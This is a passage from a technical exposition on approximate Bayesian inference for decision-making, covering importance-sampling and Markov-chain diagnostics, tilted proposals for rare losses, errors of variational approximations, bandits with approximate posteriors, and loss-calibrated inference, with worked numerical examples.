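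The k-hat diagnostic is useful even when the weights are bounded and their variance is finite. In one experiment, Vehtari and colleagues drew 10,000 values from a proposal with thicker tails than the normal target. The weights were bounded in every dimension, but by 128 dimensions all but a few were practically zero. The largest weights drawn were still far below the bound, so the run behaved as if the weights had infinite variance, and k-hat correctly indicated this.

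Extrapolation can go wrong if the tail changes shape beyond the drawn weights. *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (Vehtari, Gelman and Gabry, 2015), an earlier version of the paper, compares three pairs of posteriors and proposals. With 100 draws, the k-hat values were 0.66, 0.66 and 0.64. With many more draws, they were 0.66, 0.47 and −0.28. This kind of error is safe because two of the tails were lighter than they had looked with 100 draws.

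A low k-hat can also be misleading. In the example with a million values, a typical run draws 1,000 equal weights and misses the huge one. The 2024 paper acknowledges that such cases can be constructed, but reports that none came up in its simulations and applications, except with very few draws. Still, a sampler that covers some humps accurately and misses the rest, like those Xu tested, also produces nearly constant weights. Since k-hat uses only those weights, a low value does not show that the sampler has found all the humps.

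### Convergence checks for Markov chains

Markov chain draws have no importance weights, so analysts compare several chains instead. The standard statistic, R-hat, is roughly the standard deviation of all the draws divided by the typical standard deviation within a chain, so it is close to 1 when the chains agree. Vehtari, Gelman and colleagues (2019), in *Rank-normalization, folding, and localization*, show that the traditional version can miss a chain that explores the tails poorly. They simulated four chains of 1,000 draws each and gave one of them a third of the others' variance. R-hat stayed well below 1.1, then a common threshold, in all 1,000 repetitions.

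The improved version of R-hat replaces the draws with their ranks, so it also works when the variance is infinite. It then repeats the comparison between chains using each draw's distance from the median. If one chain stays too close to the middle, its distances are unusually small, and the chains disagree in this second comparison. The paper recommends running at least four chains and using the draws only if R-hat is below 1.01 and the effective sample size is above 400.

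For Markov chains, the effective sample size measures the loss from correlation between draws, not from unequal weights. It can be much lower in the tails than in the middle of the distribution. Vehtari and colleagues therefore define the tail effective sample size as the smaller of the values for the 5 percent and 95 percent quantile estimates. They also calculate the effective sample size for narrow intervals, to find places where the chain moves slowly.

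These tails are still much more likely than many disasters. Out of 4,000 independent draws, about 200 lie beyond each of the two quantiles. A region with posterior probability 0.001 receives only about 4 draws, and one with probability 0.0001 receives none about two thirds of the time. An analyst can also apply the checks to an action's utility, but if every chain misses the region where the action does badly, the utility does not vary across the draws and there is nothing to compare.

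The chains can also agree because they all miss the same part of the posterior. In the previous section's example with a large and a small hump, four chains of 20,000 steps that all start in the large hump have a 99 percent chance of never finding the small one. R-hat will then be close to 1 if they mix well within the large hump. If one chain starts in the small hump and stays there, R-hat is large and the effective sample size falls to about the number of humps found. The paper recommends varied starting points for this reason, but acknowledges that the new R-hat "can be defeated too".

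### Tilting the draws towards bad outcomes

If the analyst knows where an action's bad outcomes lie, importance sampling can direct draws there. Chatterjee and Diaconis's Theorem 1.3 gives the number of draws needed to estimate the probability of an event A with small relative error. Let L_A be the KL divergence from the posterior conditioned on A to the proposal. If the log weights are concentrated under the conditioned posterior, about e^(L_A) draws are necessary and sufficient. When the proposal is the posterior, L_A is ln(1/P(A)), so about 1/P(A) draws are needed.

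One of their examples is the chance of at least 90 heads in 100 tosses of a fair coin, which is about 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁷. Simulating fair tosses would take around 10¹⁷ runs to see the event once. The analyst can instead use a tilted proposal, simulating a coin that lands heads 90 percent of the time and correcting with weights. By direct calculation, e^(L_A) is then about 5, and 1,000 runs estimate the probability with a relative standard error of 7 percent.

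A tilted proposal that works well for one action can be useless for another. Suppose the posterior is normal with mean 0 and variance 1. One action leads to disaster if θ is above 4 and another if θ is below −4, each with posterior probability 0.00003. With 1,000 draws from a normal proposal centered at 4 with variance 1, the relative standard error for the first disaster's probability is 7 percent, while posterior sampling would need about seven million draws for the same accuracy. But the proposal gives the second disaster a probability of only 6 × 10⁻¹⁶, so almost certainly no draw will land there and its estimated probability will be zero. A maximizer using these estimates would account for the first action's risk but not the second's, and could choose the second even if its disaster were far worse.

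The tilt also makes estimates for ordinary outcomes much less accurate. Using a proposal centered at 4 for a posterior centered at 0 reverses the earlier normal example, with ρ = e¹⁶, or about 8.9 million. Tilting too far can also harm the estimate it is meant to improve. Centering the proposal at 8 instead of 4 would multiply the number of draws needed for the first disaster by about 2,400. *Efficiency versus Robustness under Tail Misspecification* (2026) warns of this problem in estimating large financial losses, where an aggressive shift can concentrate the weight on a few draws even when the variance is finite.

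A mixture of proposals can cover several actions. If the analyst takes a third of the draws from each of three normal distributions, centered at −4, 0 and 4, and computes the weights from the mixture density, no weight exceeds 3. With 1,000 draws, the relative standard error for each disaster is about 12 percent. But each additional disaster in a different place needs its own share of the draws, so the total number of draws grows roughly in proportion to the number of such disasters, not to its logarithm.

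The analyst also has to find the bad regions. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) adapts a mixture during sampling, using heavy-tailed components to search for failures and light-tailed ones to sample them efficiently. The heavy-tailed components lose their advantage in high dimensions.

When there are too many actions for one mixture, the analyst can choose an action first and then test it with new draws tilted towards its bad outcomes. In the previous section's example with 20 risky actions, a tilted batch would reveal the loss that a second batch of posterior draws often missed. Another risky action that had looked safe would then rank first, so the analyst would have to test each such action in turn, with a new tilt each time, before the safe action ranked first.

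## Variational approximations, whose error more computation does not remove

In importance sampling, the weights correct for the difference between the proposal and the posterior. A variational approximation uses the fitted distribution q without weights, so the difference stays in every estimate. If the decision-maker can compute expectations under q exactly, the error for action a is

Û(a) − U(a) = E_q[u(a, θ)] − E[u(a, θ)],

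where the second expectation is under the posterior. This is a fixed number for each action. If the decision-maker estimates the first expectation from n draws of q, a sampling error comes on top, and more draws shrink only that part. Running the optimizer for longer helps until it finds the best member of the chosen family. After that, only a richer family can bring q closer to the posterior.

Because the error is fixed, every run overestimates the same actions, and maximizing over the estimates selects one of them, as it would with noisy estimates. The earlier remedy of choosing with one set of draws and evaluating with another does not help, because fresh draws from q estimate the same wrong value.

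### One bound for every action

For utilities between 0 and 1, the error of any action is at most the total variation distance between q and the posterior. Pinsker's inequality states that this distance is at most √(KL/2), where KL is the KL divergence between the two distributions in either order. Therefore

|Û(a) − U(a)| ≤ √(KL/2) for every action a.

*Stability-based Generalization Bounds for Variational Inference* (2025) uses the same two steps, from KL divergence to total variation and then to bounded losses, to bound how much a variational method overfits its training data.

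This guarantee is already uniform. It does not depend on the number of actions or on a covering number, and it holds however the search uses earlier answers. A KL divergence of 0.005 keeps every error within 0.05 and the regret within 0.1. If the decision-maker then uses 3,500 draws from q to compare a million actions fixed in advance, sampling adds at most another 0.05 to every error with 95 percent probability, by the earlier sample-size formula.

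Divergences this small are unusual in practice. Huggins, Kasprzak and colleagues (2019), in *Validated Variational Inference via Practical Posterior Error Bounds*, report that the KL divergence from a variational approximation to the posterior can easily be between 1 and nearly 500. When the divergence is 2, Pinsker's bound is already 1, which no error can exceed anyway. The analyst also usually does not know the divergence. The optimizer works with a quantity that differs from it by the logarithm of the posterior's unknown normalizing constant, so the analyst can rank two candidates for q but cannot tell how good the better one is.

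The bound also grows in proportion to the range of the utility, and it gives no limit at all when the utility is unbounded.

### Leaving out a region

Suppose q is identical to the posterior except that it omits a region of posterior probability 0.001 and scales up the rest to compensate. The ratio of q's density to the posterior's is then 1/0.999 wherever q has any probability, so the KL divergence from q to the posterior is −ln 0.999, or about 0.001. If an action loses 10,000 in the omitted region, that region contributes 10 to the action's posterior expected loss, and the estimate computed from q leaves out all of it.

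If the action gains 1 everywhere else, its true expected utility is about −9, but its estimated expected utility is 1. An agent that maximizes estimated expected utility therefore prefers it to a safe action worth 0.5 and loses about 9.5 in true expected utility. More draws from q do not correct this error because none will fall in the omitted region, whereas ten thousand draws from the posterior would almost certainly include it.

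Fitting q by the KL divergence in the other order, from the posterior to q, would not rule out this error, because the error can occur even when the divergences in both orders are small. The divergence from the posterior to q is infinite here because q gives the region zero probability. If q instead gives the region a probability of one in a billion, that divergence is only about 0.013, but the expected loss is still wrong by almost 10.

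Omitting a share p of the posterior adds −ln(1 − p) to the KL divergence from q to the posterior. Omitting half adds 0.69, and keeping only one of eight equal humps adds about 2.1. Both would count as good fits by the standards that Huggins and colleagues report.

### Leaving out a correlation

A mean-field approximation treats the components of θ as independent. Suppose the posterior is normal with two components, θ₁ and θ₂, which each have mean 1 and variance 1 and have correlation 0.99. *Thompson Sampling with Approximate Inference* (Phan, Abbasi-Yadkori and Domke, 2019) gives the formula for the independent normal distribution that minimizes the usual KL divergence. This distribution has the right means, and the variance of each component is 1 divided by the matching diagonal entry of the inverse covariance matrix. Here each variance is 1 − 0.99², or about 0.02, which is the variance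 θ₁ would have if θ₂ were known.

The posterior variance is 1.99 along the direction in which both components rise together and 0.01 along the direction in which one rises as the other falls. Under q, the variance is 0.02 in every direction. The KL divergence from q to the posterior is 1.96, so Pinsker's inequality only guarantees that the total variation distance is at most 0.99, when its maximum possible value is 1.

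Let an action be a pair of holdings that pays x₁θ₁ + x₂θ₂, and let its utility be the payoff minus half the squared deviation of the payoff from its posterior mean. The expected utility is then the mean payoff minus half its variance. With x units of each component,

U = 2x − 1.99x², while Û = 2x − 0.0199x².

The best holding is about 0.5 units of each, with an expected utility of 0.5. Maximizing Û instead leads to holding about 50 units of each. Û is 50 for that choice, but the true expected utility is about −4,925, which is worse than the 0 from holding nothing.

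The estimates are wrong by only about 0.5 for holdings near the true optimum, so a test on modest holdings would give little warning. The error grows with the square of the holding, and the search moves towards large holdings because they have almost no risk under q.

Minimizing the KL divergence in the other order gives each component its correct variance of 1. The maximizer then holds one unit of each, for a true expected utility of 0.01 and a much smaller regret of 0.49. But this q overstates the variance of a bet on the difference between the components by a factor of 100. A normal distribution that allows for correlation would fit this posterior exactly.

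### Bounds on means and variances

When the posterior is not normal, the mean of q can be wrong too. Huggins and colleagues construct pairs of single-peaked distributions in which the KL divergence from q to the posterior is below 0.9 but the means differ by arbitrarily many posterior standard deviations. In another example, q is a standard normal distribution and the posterior is a t-distribution, which has heavier tails. The divergence stays below 0.12, but the posterior variance grows without limit as the degrees of freedom fall towards 2. At 2.01 degrees of freedom, the posterior variance is 201, compared with 1 under q.

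KL divergence allows this because it does not depend on distances between values of θ. Stretching the scale of θ leaves the divergence unchanged but multiplies any error in the mean. Huggins and colleagues therefore use the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest root-mean-square distance achievable by pairing draws from q with draws from the posterior.

If this distance is at most ε, the posterior mean and the standard deviation of each component are within ε of their values under q. For any utility whose slope in θ never exceeds L, the expected utility under q is within Lε of its posterior value. This bound is again uniform over actions and covers unbounded utilities, but not ones that jump or fall very steeply at the edge of a bad region. In the mean-field example, the distance is 1.27, and each standard deviation is 0.14 under q instead of 1.

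The Wasserstein distance is itself intractable, so Huggins and colleagues bound it by

C × (ρ − 1)^(1/4),

where C depends on the fourth moments of q, and ρ is the quantity that governs importance sampling with q as the proposal. Since ρ also involves the unknown constant of the posterior, they replace it with an upper limit. The average log weight under q, before scaling, is a lower bound on the log of the constant, and half the log of the average squared weight is an upper bound. Twice the gap between the two is at least ln ρ.

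The result is finite only if q has finite fourth moments and covers the whole posterior with tails heavy enough to keep ρ finite. For the mean-field normal distribution above, ρ is infinite because the posterior variance along one direction is more than twice the variance of q in that direction. Huggins and colleagues recommend instead fitting independent t-distributions with 40 degrees of freedom by minimizing the upper bound.

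They tested the method on a standard model of treatment effects at eight schools and on a small regression with two correlated coefficients. For the schools model, they treated long Markov chain runs as the truth. The table's last column gives the overall spread of the posterior. Covariance errors are shown as square roots so that every entry is on the same scale.

| Approximation | Bound on the distance | Error in means | Error in standard deviations | Error in covariance | Posterior spread |
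|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight schools, original parameters | 983 | 0.10 | 1.1 | 8.4 | 9.7 |
| Eight schools, rescaled parameters | 15 | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.95 | 9.7 |
| Regression, independent coefficients | 4.4 | 0.01 | 0.73 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Regression, correlated coefficients | 0.39 | 0.01 | below 0.01 | below 0.1 | 0.93 |

The bounds identify the bad fits, but they are loose. For the rescaled model, no error exceeds 1, but the bound is 15, which is larger than the spread of the posterior. A decision-maker who relied on this bound would have to treat a fairly accurate approximation as uninformative.

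The analyst also has to estimate the bound from draws of q. If q entirely omits a region of the posterior, the draws all have equal weights and the estimated bound is zero, even though the bound is valid only when q covers the whole posterior. Huggins and colleagues accept the bound only if k-hat is at most 0.7, but equal weights pass that check.

In the regression, they also fitted independent coefficients by minimizing the upper bound. This q had a reassuring k-hat of 0.34 but a covariance error of 0.72. Using it as a proposal and weighting its draws reduced the error to 0.11. Weighting makes the otherwise fixed error shrink with more draws, provided that the tails of q are heavy enough. For the independent fit in the table, which has a k-hat of 0.92, weighting reduced the covariance error only from 0.92 to 0.82.

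### The worst choice between two actions

Accurate means and variances do not by themselves ensure a good decision. Andrews and Shapiro (2025), in *Communicating Scientific Uncertainty via Approximate Posteriors*, bound the regret directly. They consider an analyst who reports an approximate posterior to readers who face many different decisions and all treat the report as exact. Their theorem covers any approximation, including a variational one.

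Suppose a reader chooses c when b is best. Both actions would still be available if the reader had no others, and the regret would be the same. The regret in any problem is therefore at most that of the worst problem with two actions, which is the largest value of

E[u(b, θ) − u(c, θ)] over all pairs with E_q[u(b, θ) − u(c, θ)] ≤ 0.

The condition means that c looks at least as good as b under q. Adding actions does not raise this limit, whereas the sampling bounds for a finite list of actions grow with the logarithm of the number of actions. If the readers' decisions are varied enough, one of those decisions attains the limit.

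If utilities can be any functions with range λ, the limit is at most 2λ times the total variation distance. For example, suppose an event has probability 0.6 under the posterior and 0.5 under q, and a winning bet pays 1. Betting on the event and betting against it then have the same expected payoff under q. Under the posterior, betting against it has an expected payoff 0.2 lower, which is twice the distance of 0.1.

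Andrews and Shapiro argue that most readers have simpler utilities. They take θ to be a single number and assume that, as θ increases, the rises in the utility add up to at most λ, and so do the falls. Every utility with range λ that only rises, only falls, or has a single peak or trough meets this condition, but one that swings up and down repeatedly does not. The relevant measure is then the signed Kolmogorov distance. It compares the probability that θ is at most t under the two distributions, and adds the largest amount by which the first probability exceeds the second at any t to the largest amount by which it falls short. This sum is also the largest difference between the two distributions in the probability of any interval.

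For readers who accept the analyst's prior, the regret is at most 2λ times this distance. If the class of utilities is otherwise unrestricted, the worst two-action problem has a regret of at least λ times the distance. The upper limit is larger for readers who reweight the report to fit their own priors. It is 14λ times the distance if the reader's prior density is within a factor of two of the analyst's and the ratio of the two densities does not rise and fall too much.

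The restriction also makes the bound useful for sampling methods. For n independent draws from a continuous posterior, the signed Kolmogorov distance shrinks like 1/√n, whereas the total variation distance stays at 1.

The paper's main example uses an experiment on telephone calls that encourage people to vote. A normal approximation to the posterior for the effect of a call is almost exact, at a distance of 0.005 from the true posterior. A separate normal approximation to the posterior for the cost per additional vote, which is the cost of a call divided by its effect, is at a distance of 0.052. Andrews and Shapiro consider campaign managers who divide a budget between calls and a rally, and whose loss is the probability of defeat. Under the approximation for cost, a manager with the analyst's prior spends the whole budget on calls. Under the exact posterior, the same manager would spend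 nothing on calls, so using the approximation raises the probability of defeat by 0.036. For a manager with a somewhat more pessimistic prior, the increase is 0.046. There is no increase for very pessimistic or very optimistic managers, because they would choose the same plan under both posteriors.

Drawing from the good approximation for the effect and converting each draw into a cost would have avoided this error. The distance would have stayed at 0.005, because it depends only on the probabilities of intervals and so does not change when a positive effect is converted into a cost.

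Andrews and Shapiro also examined 81 estimates from 14 articles published in the *American Economic Review* in 2021, using a bootstrap distribution in place of the posterior. The distance between the bootstrap distribution and the conventional normal approximation exceeded 0.1 for 72 percent of the estimates and 0.2 for 32 percent.

### Approximations that affect what the agent learns

When an agent chooses repeatedly, its choices also determine what evidence it sees. In a bandit problem, the agent picks one of several actions at each step, observes a random reward for that action only, and updates its posterior. Regret is the difference in mean reward between the truly best action and the chosen one, summed over all T steps.

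Thompson sampling, a popular method for such problems, draws one θ from the posterior at each step and picks the action that is best for that draw. With exact draws, total regret grows like √T in standard problems, so the average regret per step goes to zero. *Kernel-based guarantees for nonlinear parametric models in Bayesian optimization* (2026) explains that with exact draws, the value the draw gives to the chosen action matches the value of the best action on average, so a proof has to control the error only at the chosen action. With an approximate posterior, the two values no longer match on average, so the proof must also control the error at the best action.

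Phan and colleagues prove that a small constant divergence at every step can make regret grow in proportion to T. This can happen in two ways, which require different remedies.

In the first case, q makes the agent explore too much. Suppose action 1 is better and the agent has nearly learned this, but at each step q puts slightly more probability than the posterior does on values of θ for which action 2 is better. If the KL divergence from the posterior to q can be as large as 0.01, the agent can keep choosing action 2 in one percent of steps forever. If the mean rewards differ by 0.1, the agent loses about 1,000 in expected reward over a million steps. Extra exploration doesn't help, because the agent already has the evidence it needs.

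In the second, an agent that samples from q explores too little. Suppose the prior gives action 2 a 99 percent chance of being better, and the mean reward of action 2 is independent of the difference between the two actions. Let q be the posterior restricted to the values of θ for which action 2 is better. The KL divergence from q to the posterior is then −ln 0.99, about 0.01, and the agent always picks action 2. The rewards of action 2 give no information about the difference, so the posterior probability stays at 99 percent and the divergence at 0.01. If action 1 is in fact better, the agent loses the full difference at every step. Exact Thompson sampling would have tried action 1 about once in the first hundred steps.

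A small amount of forced exploration fixes the second failure. At step t, the agent picks a random action with a probability that goes to zero as t grows but sums to infinity over all steps. If that probability is 1/t, the agent makes only about 14 random choices in the first million steps. Under some conditions on the prior and the rewards, Phan and colleagues prove that the average regret then goes to zero, even if the divergence from q to the posterior is a large constant.

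The order of the divergence explains the difference. When every action is tried repeatedly, the posterior probability that action 2 is better eventually falls to, say, one in a million. If q still gave it a probability of one half, the KL divergence from q to the posterior would be at least 6.2 and would grow without limit as evidence accumulated. Any fixed limit on this divergence therefore forces the probability under q that action 2 is better toward zero. The divergence from the posterior to q could be as low as 0.69, however strong the evidence became. Most variational methods minimize the divergence from q to the posterior, so forced exploration suits them. In simulations with 50 actions and 3,000 steps, it lowered the regret of a mean-field approximation. It did not help in a two-action problem where the approximation's variances were about 20 times too large.

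Limiting the divergence in both orders rules out both constructions. *Generalized Bayesian Upper Confidence Bound with Approximate Inference for Bandit Problems* (Huang, Lam and colleagues, 2022) studies a method that picks the action with the highest upper quantile under q. For rewards of 0 or 1, its regret grows like √T, up to logarithmic factors, if both KL divergences stay below a constant. If only one of them does, the regret can still grow in proportion to T. *Bayesian Bandit Algorithms with Approximate Inference in Stochastic Linear Bandits* (Huang, Lam and Zhang, 2024) obtains a similar result for Thompson sampling when mean rewards are linear in a set of features. The regret bound keeps its rate in T, and only its constants grow, if two members of a family of divergences that includes both KL divergences are limited. However, fitting q by the usual criterion does not directly control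 the divergence in the other order.

Another solution is to make the approximation more accurate as evidence arrives. *Rethinking Langevin Thompson Sampling from A Stochastic Approximation Perspective* (2025) lists several sampling methods with good regret bounds, most of which use random walks guided by the slope of the log posterior density.

### How quickly the approximation has to improve

An August 2026 paper works out the rate of improvement needed for a related task. Ohn (2026), in *Fast rates in Bayesian online learning with approximate posteriors*, considers an agent that predicts a sequence of outcomes and pays a logarithmic loss for each. The agent chooses no actions, and regret is its total loss minus that of the best fixed parameter value, θ*. Let ε_t be the root-mean-square Wasserstein distance of the exact posterior from θ* after t observations, and let α_t be that of the approximation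 from the exact posterior. The approximation then adds at most a constant times

the sum over t of (ε_t α_t + α_t²)

to the expected regret. Each term is a product of two small quantities because the expected loss is flat around θ*, so a small displacement there costs very little.

In regular problems with a fixed number of parameters, ε_t falls like 1/√t, and the exact posterior has regret of order ln T. If α_t also falls like 1/√t, the added terms are of order 1/t and sum to order ln T, so the rate is unchanged. A cruder analysis would add α_t itself at each step, for a total of order √T. If α_t stays constant, the α_t² terms sum to a multiple of T.

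Ohn proves that, for a widely used variational approximation to Gaussian processes, the squared Wasserstein distance between q and the posterior is at most a constant times the largest posterior variance in any direction times the KL divergence from q to the posterior. This bound shrinks as the posterior narrows, even if the KL divergence stays the same. The approximation keeps the exact method's rate of regret, and it needs far less computation when it uses the smallest suitable number of summary variables.

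The mean-field example behaves the same way. If the posterior variances fall like 1/t and the correlation stays at 0.99, the KL divergence remains at 1.96, but the Wasserstein distance falls like 1.27/√t. That is fast enough for Ohn's bound, where the bound's other conditions hold. A maximizer with no limit on its holdings does not benefit, because it increases its holdings in proportion as the estimated variance falls. It still holds a hundred times too much, and its regret grows like 4,925t.

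Ohn's bound also depends on the exact posterior concentrating around θ*. In the finite-dimensional case, the proof assumes a bounded parameter space, a smooth loss, and a penalty that makes the total loss curve upwards everywhere. In the bandit example where q never tries action 1, the posterior probability that action 1 is better stays at one percent, so the exact posterior never concentrates around the truth.

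## Fitting the approximation to the decision

Most of the detail in a posterior has no effect on a particular choice. A decision-maker who knows the actions and utilities before computing the approximation can therefore make it most accurate for the values of θ that affect which action is best. Researchers call this loss-calibrated inference.

Lacoste-Julien and colleagues judge an approximation q by the regret, under the exact posterior, of the action that is best under q. This regret equals the KL divergence from the posterior to q when the action is to report a density for θ and the loss is minus the log of that density at the true value. For other decisions, an approximation with a small KL divergence in either order can lead to a bad action. In their nuclear plant example, minimizing the divergence from the posterior to q gives a Gaussian with the posterior's mean and variance, but this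 Gaussian understates the probability of a meltdown and leads to the wrong action.

Minimizing the regret directly would require the expected utilities that the decision-maker cannot compute, so practical methods minimize something else.

### Alternating between the fit and the action

Suppose all utilities are positive. For any distribution q and any action a, Jensen's inequality gives

log U(a) ≥ E_q[log u(a, θ)] − KL divergence from q to the posterior.

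The gap between the two sides is the KL divergence from q to a utility-weighted posterior, whose density is the posterior density times u(a, θ)/U(a). Lacoste-Julien and colleagues raise the right side by alternating two steps:

1. Keep the action fixed and find the q in the chosen family that is closest to the utility-weighted posterior for that action.
2. Keep q fixed and find the action with the highest expected log utility under q.

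The algorithm stops when the action no longer changes, which usually took fewer than five rounds in the experiments. If the approximating family contains the utility-weighted posterior, no round can lower the true expected utility of the current action. With a restricted family, only the bound is guaranteed not to decrease.

The first step gives extra weight to values of θ at which the current action does well, so the algorithm can get stuck. In the example of the computer that is in good condition with probability 0.4, adding €1 to every utility makes them all positive. Doing nothing then yields €31 or €1, and repairing yields €21. If q can be any distribution and the algorithm starts from doing nothing, the first step raises the probability of "good" to 0.4 × 31/13 = 0.95. Under this q, the expected log utility is 3.28 for doing nothing and 3.04 for repairing, so the algorithm stops there,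 with a regret of €8. On the original scale, the expected utility of doing nothing is €28.60 under q instead of €12. If the algorithm starts from repairing, it stays with repairing.

If we add €10 to every utility instead of €1, the algorithm no longer gets stuck and switches to repairing after one round. Adding a constant to every utility never changes the best action, but it does change the fit. *Variational Bayesian Decision-making for Continuous Utilities* (Kuśmierczyk, Sakaya and Klami, 2019) shows that calibration is strongest when the lowest possible utility is zero and disappears as the constant grows, leaving the standard variational method. In the computer example, the algorithm is most likely to get stuck when calibration is strongest.

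Lacoste-Julien and colleagues also give a simpler version that uses losses. It picks q to minimize the KL divergence from q to the posterior plus the current action's expected loss divided by a constant M, which must be larger than any loss. It then takes the action with the lowest expected loss under q, whereas the original algorithm's action may not be the best under q. However, the steps no longer raise a valid bound. If the computer owner measures losses from €30 and sets M to 31, the first fit still overestimates the value of doing nothing, but puts it at €19.10, just below €20, so the algorithm switches to repairing.

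With a short list of actions, one can avoid the dependence on the starting point by fitting a separate q for each action and comparing the bounds. Since each bound is at most log U(a), a value read off it never overestimates an action. If g is the gap at the best action b, the action with the highest bound has

regret ≤ U(b) × (1 − e^(−g)).

The fit only has to be good for the best action. However, U(b) includes any constant added to the utilities, so such a constant can make this limit large.

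### Weighting by loss instead of utility

Suppose 99 percent of the posterior for the nuclear plant's temperature lies in a hump at safe temperatures and 1 percent in a hump above the meltdown point. If the reactor is left on, the loss is 1 at a safe temperature and 10,000 in a meltdown. If it is shut down, the loss is 50. The expected loss is then about 101 for leaving it on and 50 for shutting it down. Suppose also that each q in the approximating family can reproduce only one of the humps.

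If utility is defined as 10,001 minus the loss, the best q for either action covers the safe hump. The bounds then correspond to utilities of 9,900 for leaving the reactor on and 9,851 for shutting it down, while the true values are 9,900 and 9,951. The method therefore leaves the reactor on, even though it fits q separately for each action. Missing 1 percent of the posterior lowers the estimated utility of shutting down by about 100, which is more than its true advantage of 51.

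Jaiswal, Honnappa and Rao (2019), in *Risk-Sensitive Variational Bayes*, apply the same inequality to losses. For each action they maximize

E_q[log loss] − KL divergence from q to the posterior

over q, and then choose the action for which this maximum is lowest. The best q for leaving the reactor on now covers the meltdown hump, because 0.01 × 10,000 is much larger than 0.99 × 1. The estimated losses are 100 for leaving it on and 49.5 for shutting it down, so the method shuts it down.

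However, the bound now lies below the true loss, which makes actions look better than they are. The expected loss of the chosen action is at most e^g times that of the best action, but g is now the gap at the chosen action, and the method may choose an action because its gap is large. Suppose the posterior has eight equally likely humps and q can cover only one. An action that loses 10 in every hump has an estimated loss of 10/8 = 1.25. An action that loses 16 in one hump and almost nothing elsewhere has an estimated loss of 2, which is correct. The method picks the first action, although its expected loss is 10, five times that of the second.

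This method is one member of a larger class. For any function R of the loss and any s > 0,

(1/s) log E[e^(sR)] = max over q of {E_q[R] − (1/s) × KL divergence from q to the posterior},

where q ranges over all distributions for which the divergence is defined. One can read the right side as a contest in which an opponent shifts probability towards bad outcomes but pays for departing from the posterior. Restricting q to a simple family makes the maximum computable. A constant R gives the standard variational fit, and R = log loss with s = 1 gives the calibrated method above.

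If R is the loss itself, the decision-maker is being cautious as well as approximating, and minimizing this quantity is a different goal from maximizing expected utility. For example, a loss of 10 with probability 0.1 has an expected value of 1, but it counts as 1.6 when s = 0.1 and as 7.7 when s = 1.

Jaiswal and colleagues also calculate the expected loss that results from treating the calibrated q as the posterior. When q is unrestricted, this equals the true expected loss plus the ratio of the loss's variance to its mean. The same formula holds for utilities. For doing nothing, with €1 added, it gives 13 + 216/13 = 29.6, and subtracting the €1 gives the exaggerated €28.60 found above. Reporting the value of the chosen action therefore requires the bound or a separate estimate, not the calibrated q.

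### Gains in experiments

Morais and Pillow build the utility into expectation propagation. Ordinary expectation propagation writes the posterior as the prior times one factor for each observation and approximates each factor by a Gaussian one. It repeatedly replaces one Gaussian factor with the exact factor, finds the Gaussian with the same mean and variance as the result, and divides out the other factors to get the new Gaussian factor.

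The calibrated version adds the utility as one more factor. Before updating this factor, it selects the best action under the product of the other factors, which approximates the posterior without the utility. This only partly separates the choice of action from the weighting that exaggerates the action's value, because the utility factor still influences the other factors when the method updates them.

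In Morais and Pillow's version of the reactor problem, only this method led to the decision to shut the reactor down. The ordinary and calibrated variational methods and ordinary expectation propagation all led to the decision to leave it on.

On less extreme problems, calibration made little difference. Lacoste-Julien and colleagues classified simulated data with unequal costs for false positives and false negatives. They scored each method from 0, for the best decisions under the posterior, to 1, for always making the opposite decision. Their baseline was the Laplace approximation, a Gaussian fitted to the peak of the posterior. With false positives about a fifth as costly as false negatives, calibration lowered its score from 0.0099 to 0.0084, while uncalibrated expectation propagation scored 0.0011. With false positives a twentieth as costly, calibration lowered the Laplace score from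 0.1891 to 0.1890, and expectation propagation scored 0.0033.

Morais and Pillow repeated this kind of test. The variational methods scored between 0.05 and 0.15, and expectation propagation never scored above 0.002. Calibrating the approximation to the decision made no statistically significant difference to either. In these problems, using a better general approximation helped far more than calibrating a poor one.

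Kuśmierczyk and colleagues extended the variational method to continuous decisions. Calibration reduced the average loss by 1 percent on the eight schools model and by 1 to 4 percent when predicting how often users of a music website listened to particular artists. The standard method was about ten times faster in the music problem, so a fair comparison would give it a richer family of approximations and the same computing time as the calibrated method.

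The benefit also shrinks as data accumulate. In *Asymptotic Consistency of Loss-Calibrated Variational Bayes*, Jaiswal, Honnappa and Rao (2019) point out that multiplying the posterior by a loss is equivalent to changing the prior. With enough data the prior stops mattering, and they prove that, under regularity conditions, both the calibrated and the standard method then lead to the best decision for the true θ.

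*Risk-Sensitive Variational Bayes* bounds how far the chosen decision is from that best decision after a finite number of observations. The bound shrinks as the posterior concentrates and as the approximation error per observation falls, and it is tighter when the loss curves steeply around its minimum. But the bound's constants are unspecified, and it includes error from limited evidence, which more computation cannot remove.

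### Taking draws where the actions differ

Importance sampling can use the same idea without leaving a fixed error. Abbasnejad, Domke and Sanner (2015), in *Loss-Calibrated Monte Carlo Action Selection*, look for the proposal that makes a wrong choice least likely. They start from the inequality

Δ × P(wrong choice) ≤ expected regret ≤ Γ × P(wrong choice),

where Δ is the difference in true expected utility between the best action and the second best, and Γ is the difference between the best and the worst. With two actions, Δ and Γ are equal. For the computer owner with ten draws, both sides are 8 × 0.055, which is the expected regret of €0.44 found earlier.

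They then bound the probability of a wrong choice by a sum over pairs of actions. The only part of this sum that the proposal affects is the variance of Û(a) − Û(a′), the estimated difference between the two actions. Minimizing the total variance gives a proposal density proportional to

posterior density × √(sum over all pairs of [u(a, θ) − u(a′, θ)]²).

The square root is proportional to the standard deviation of the actions' utilities at θ, so values of θ at which all actions have the same utility receive no draws.

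The bound is weak. For the computer with ten posterior draws, it is 0.34, while the probability it bounds is 0.055. With three actions whose expected utilities are evenly spaced, it never falls below 2.7, however many draws are used, and is uninformative because the probability of a mistake cannot exceed 1. Abbasnejad and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds are not tight for more than two actions. The case for the proposal therefore depends on its performance.

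The proposal performs very well on the earlier example with 20 risky actions, each of which loses 1,000 in its own region of probability 0.001. It puts about 4.9 percent of the draws in each bad region, or about 49 out of 1,000 on average. With 1,000 draws, the chance of choosing a risky action over the safe one is below 5 percent, compared with over 99.9 percent when the 1,000 draws come from the posterior. The utilities thus determine the kind of tilt that an analyst would otherwise have to design by hand.

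Abbasnejad and colleagues tested it on power plant problems and on a robot. In one of the plant problems, running the generator has a utility of 5 if the temperature is above 5 and 2.5 otherwise, while switching it off always has a utility of 3. High temperatures have a probability of 5 percent under the posterior and 19 percent under the proposal. By direct calculation, sampling them more often in this way reduces the variance of the estimated difference in utility between the two actions by about a third.

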